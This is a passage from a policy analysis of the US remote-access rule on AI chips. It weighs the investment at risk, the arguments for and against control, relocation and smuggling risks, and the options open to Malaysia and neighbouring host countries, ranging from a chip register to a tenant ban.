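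If the pessimistic figure is right and applies to Malaysia's approvals, the country would lose about RM62 billion of planned investment, or 18 per cent of everything it approved in those nine months. This is closer to a worst case than a forecast. The same source said operators had reserved electricity early to lock in its price, sometimes expecting to make more from this than they would pay in penalties for not using it. Some of the lost capacity might never have been built anyway. Part of each investment also goes on imported equipment, so Malaysian workers and suppliers would lose much less than RM62 billion.

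Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of the data-centre capacity now running in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand has a Chinese owner or tenant. The share is higher in Malaysia and Thailand, at over 45 per cent each. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the four-country figure would be 63 per cent. These shares include ordinary servers for shopping and video apps, which the remote-access rule doesn't cover. To work out how much capacity is at risk, a host would need to know how many AI chips each tenant uses, and none of the four countries publishes that number.

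Domestic banks also have money at stake. Since 2023, borrowers have raised $48 billion for data centres in the region through syndicated loans, which groups of banks provide jointly. South-East Asian banks supplied 31 per cent, or about $15 billion, and Chinese banks supplied 12 per cent. Garcia Herrero could trace only $3.6 billion to projects that earn more than 80 per cent of their revenue from Chinese sources, and warns that this figure is low because data is scarce. A central bank could get a better estimate by asking each lender for its ten largest data-centre loans and the main tenants of those data centres.

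Other customers may fill some of the gap. According to McKinsey's *Beyond the spillover*, Western providers account for 70 per cent of demand from the largest cloud companies in East and South-East Asia, outside mainland China, and Chinese providers account for 30 per cent. A hall that ByteDance gives up in Johor could suit an American cloud company, which can bring in AI chips without a five-country licence. The company would probably negotiate a lower rent, knowing that the operator had few alternatives.

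Most of these losses would result from the US rule whatever Malaysia did. Officials estimating the cost of a new Malaysian rule should count only the loss of business that would have continued under the US rule.

### Arguments for and against tight control

US supporters of the remote-access rule argue that if China may not buy a chip because of what it could do with it, a Chinese company should not be allowed to rent the same chip in Malaysia. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives committee on China, welcomed the rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)). The US AI developer Anthropic makes a broader case for limiting China's computing, because it fears that authoritarian governments could use advanced AI for repression on an unprecedented scale (Anthropic's *2028* (2026)).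 Anthropic also competes with the Chinese developers that such limits would slow.

Some supporters mainly want better information. CNAS (2026) argued five months before the rule that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers, and that providers' informal knowledge was no substitute for structured reports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also argues for customer checks so that the US government can see how China uses its computing. The wide ranges in the estimates above support this argument. A host country could accept it without taking a view on whether Chinese AI should be slowed.

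Nvidia opposed limits on Chinese companies renting its chips abroad. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Blackwell B200 Chips Are Reportedly Accessible to China’s ByteDance* quotes the company's view that the export rules deliberately allowed clouds outside controlled countries, and that "America cannot afford to lose all of Asia next". On this argument, Chinese companies that rent Nvidia chips keep writing software for them and have less reason to fund Huawei's development. Tan argues in the Carnegie article on cloud controls that the United States can cut off remote access only once, so acting while the gains are small would give up leverage it could use later.

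Evidence from the rule's first weeks gives both camps some support. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting spending to Chinese chips, as opponents predicted. But China was already pressing its companies to buy domestic chips, and its factories can't meet the demand. ChinaTechNews' sources expect total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies to slow. In the near term, the rule therefore seems likely to leave these companies with less computing than they wanted. The main disagreement is over whether the extra orders will eventually make Chinese chips competitive, which will take years to settle.

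China's government has long described US chip controls as an abuse of national-security arguments to hold back its companies. When BIS published the Affiliates Rule in 2025, China retaliated by restricting rare-earth exports, although Tan notes that US tariffs were also a cause. The two countries suspended both measures under a truce that ends on 10 January 2027. Chinese customers have a more specific complaint, because many signed long contracts when US law allowed the service and could lose access without breaching them. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China."

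Host governments mostly want investment from both the United States and China. Fulcrum describes their choice as between US penalties that would cut off technology and a dispute with Beijing that would lose them Chinese capital. Malaysia is reluctant to choose because it attracts large investments from both. Across all sectors, MIDA counted about RM60 billion of approved investment from the United States in the first nine months of 2026, and around RM38 billion each from China and Singapore. Some of the Singaporean money may come from companies with Chinese founders or customers. Officials may also object on principle to another country deciding whom a Malaysian data centre can serve.

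Operators tend to doubt that any of this works. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of GDS who said he had also been on DayOne's board since its establishment, told Asia Times before the rule that "water always finds the level playing field". He had offshore training in mind. The remote-access rule now restricts it, so his argument depends on how many companies evade the rule or stay below the threshold. He also has an interest in the outcome, since DayOne earns most of its revenue from ByteDance. (His two posts are a further link between DayOne and its former parent for an assessor to note.)

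### Would the business move next door?

The argument host officials hear most often is that strict rules in one country send business to the next. There is some precedent for this, as pressure on Hong Kong helped its neighbours. The head of NTT's data-centre business told Asia Times that customers in the region now tend to prefer Singapore, Malaysia and other South-East Asian locations to Hong Kong. One likely reason is that US security objections forced companies to reroute planned undersea cables away from Hong Kong to places including Singapore and the Philippines.

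Those objections were about location, but the remote-access rule depends on who the customer is, so moving from Johor to Tokyo or Helsinki would not avoid it. Garcia Herrero reports that deals in Japan are already under review, and thinks ByteDance's data centres in Finland may be covered.

Chinese companies looked for more capacity abroad before the rule. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes negotiations in South-East Asia and the Middle East. In the week before BIS issued the rule, companies were contacting data-centre operators to reserve space, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). They seem to have been trying to act before a deadline rather than leaving a strict host for a lenient one.

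Reports since 19 November describe companies cutting their plans or spending more at home. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports Alibaba's warning that the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion around the world. Its chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of capacity. The nearest reported example of a move to a new location is a deal by Nscale, a British compute provider, to give Tencent access to 6,000 Nvidia GB300 chips in Indonesia (AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), citing the Financial Times). Indonesia is one of the five listed countries, and at about 60,000 TPP per chip the deal is about 30 times over the remote-access threshold, so Tencent would gain no legal advantage by choosing Indonesia over Malaysia.

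There is no good evidence yet that Chinese customers are moving between host countries, but three weeks is too short to expect much. Their contracts are long, their equipment is slow to move, and many are waiting to see how strictly BIS enforces the rule.

The risk of relocation also differs by type of business:

- Large-scale AI computing for Chinese companies has few lawful places to go.
- AI computing for other customers could move out of the five listed countries to avoid their extra licence requirement. Malaysia can't fix this by being lenient, though it might persuade BIS to process licences faster by keeping good records.
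- Ordinary servers for Chinese apps could easily move to a neighbour if a host imposed heavy checks on every Chinese tenant, since US law would not follow them there.
- Smugglers can move fastest, because they need only a company, a warehouse and a willing supplier.

The strongest evidence that export controls push smuggling into neighbouring countries comes from Thailand, where US authorities accused a Bangkok company of smuggling ten months after Malaysia introduced its export permit. The timing fits, but nobody has shown that the trade moved from Malaysia, and it may have begun before the permit. If smugglers do move this way, one country's controls mostly shift the problem, at least until its neighbours act. Fulcrum recommends regional coordination on export controls so that outside powers can't play governments off against each other. Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia could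 make a modest start by using the same form for AI chips, listing serial numbers and ultimate parent companies, and by telling each other when a shipment leaves.

### Choosing a level

The possible rules differ greatly in how much they add to US law and in how much business they put at risk.

| What the host requires | What it adds to US rules | Business it could drive away |
|---|---|---|
| Only customs declarations | Nothing | Suppliers and lenders that distrust the host's controls |
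| A register of AI chips, with serial numbers, owners and sites | Makes missing chips much easier to find | Very little honest business |
| Names, ultimate parents and chip totals of larger users | Shows officials who rents the computing | Some customers that want secrecy |
| Proof of a US licence for Chinese users above the threshold | Lets the host punish evasion under its own law | Few lawful users, since they need the licence anyway |
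| No Chinese-owned tenants or users | Removes ordinary servers and small users as well | In Malaysia, potentially more than 45% of running capacity |

The register is worth having on almost any reading of the evidence. It costs little, and it helps show that chips aren't being diverted through the host if smuggling is near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. If smuggling is near the top, Malaysia or Thailand may be losing track of tens of thousands of chips. Reporting the larger users is nearly as easy to justify, because BIS already expects data centres to collect the information. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, BIS's enforcement staff have been listing countries where Chinese companies use the chips remotely. A host with its own figures could correct mistakes on such a list.

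Requiring proof of a US licence is a harder decision because, as with Malaysia's export permit, local practice would change whenever US policy did. The host government could limit this risk by giving the requirement an end date or by letting its own minister waive it. China may also object to the requirement.

A ban on Chinese tenants is very hard to justify on these numbers. It would shut out a large amount of lawful business, including video and shopping services that need no AI chips, and would do little to stop a smuggler who uses a company with local directors.

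A host can start with the register and user reports, then monitor the effects. Garcia Herrero suggests tracking chip rental prices, Malaysia's server imports, US licences for Chinese tenants, cancelled leases and whether American cloud companies take over empty space. If Malaysia's imports fell while a less strict neighbour's rose by a similar amount, the argument that strict rules push business to other countries would look much stronger. If imports fell across the region and Chinese companies spent the money at home, Malaysia would have little to gain from relaxing its rules.
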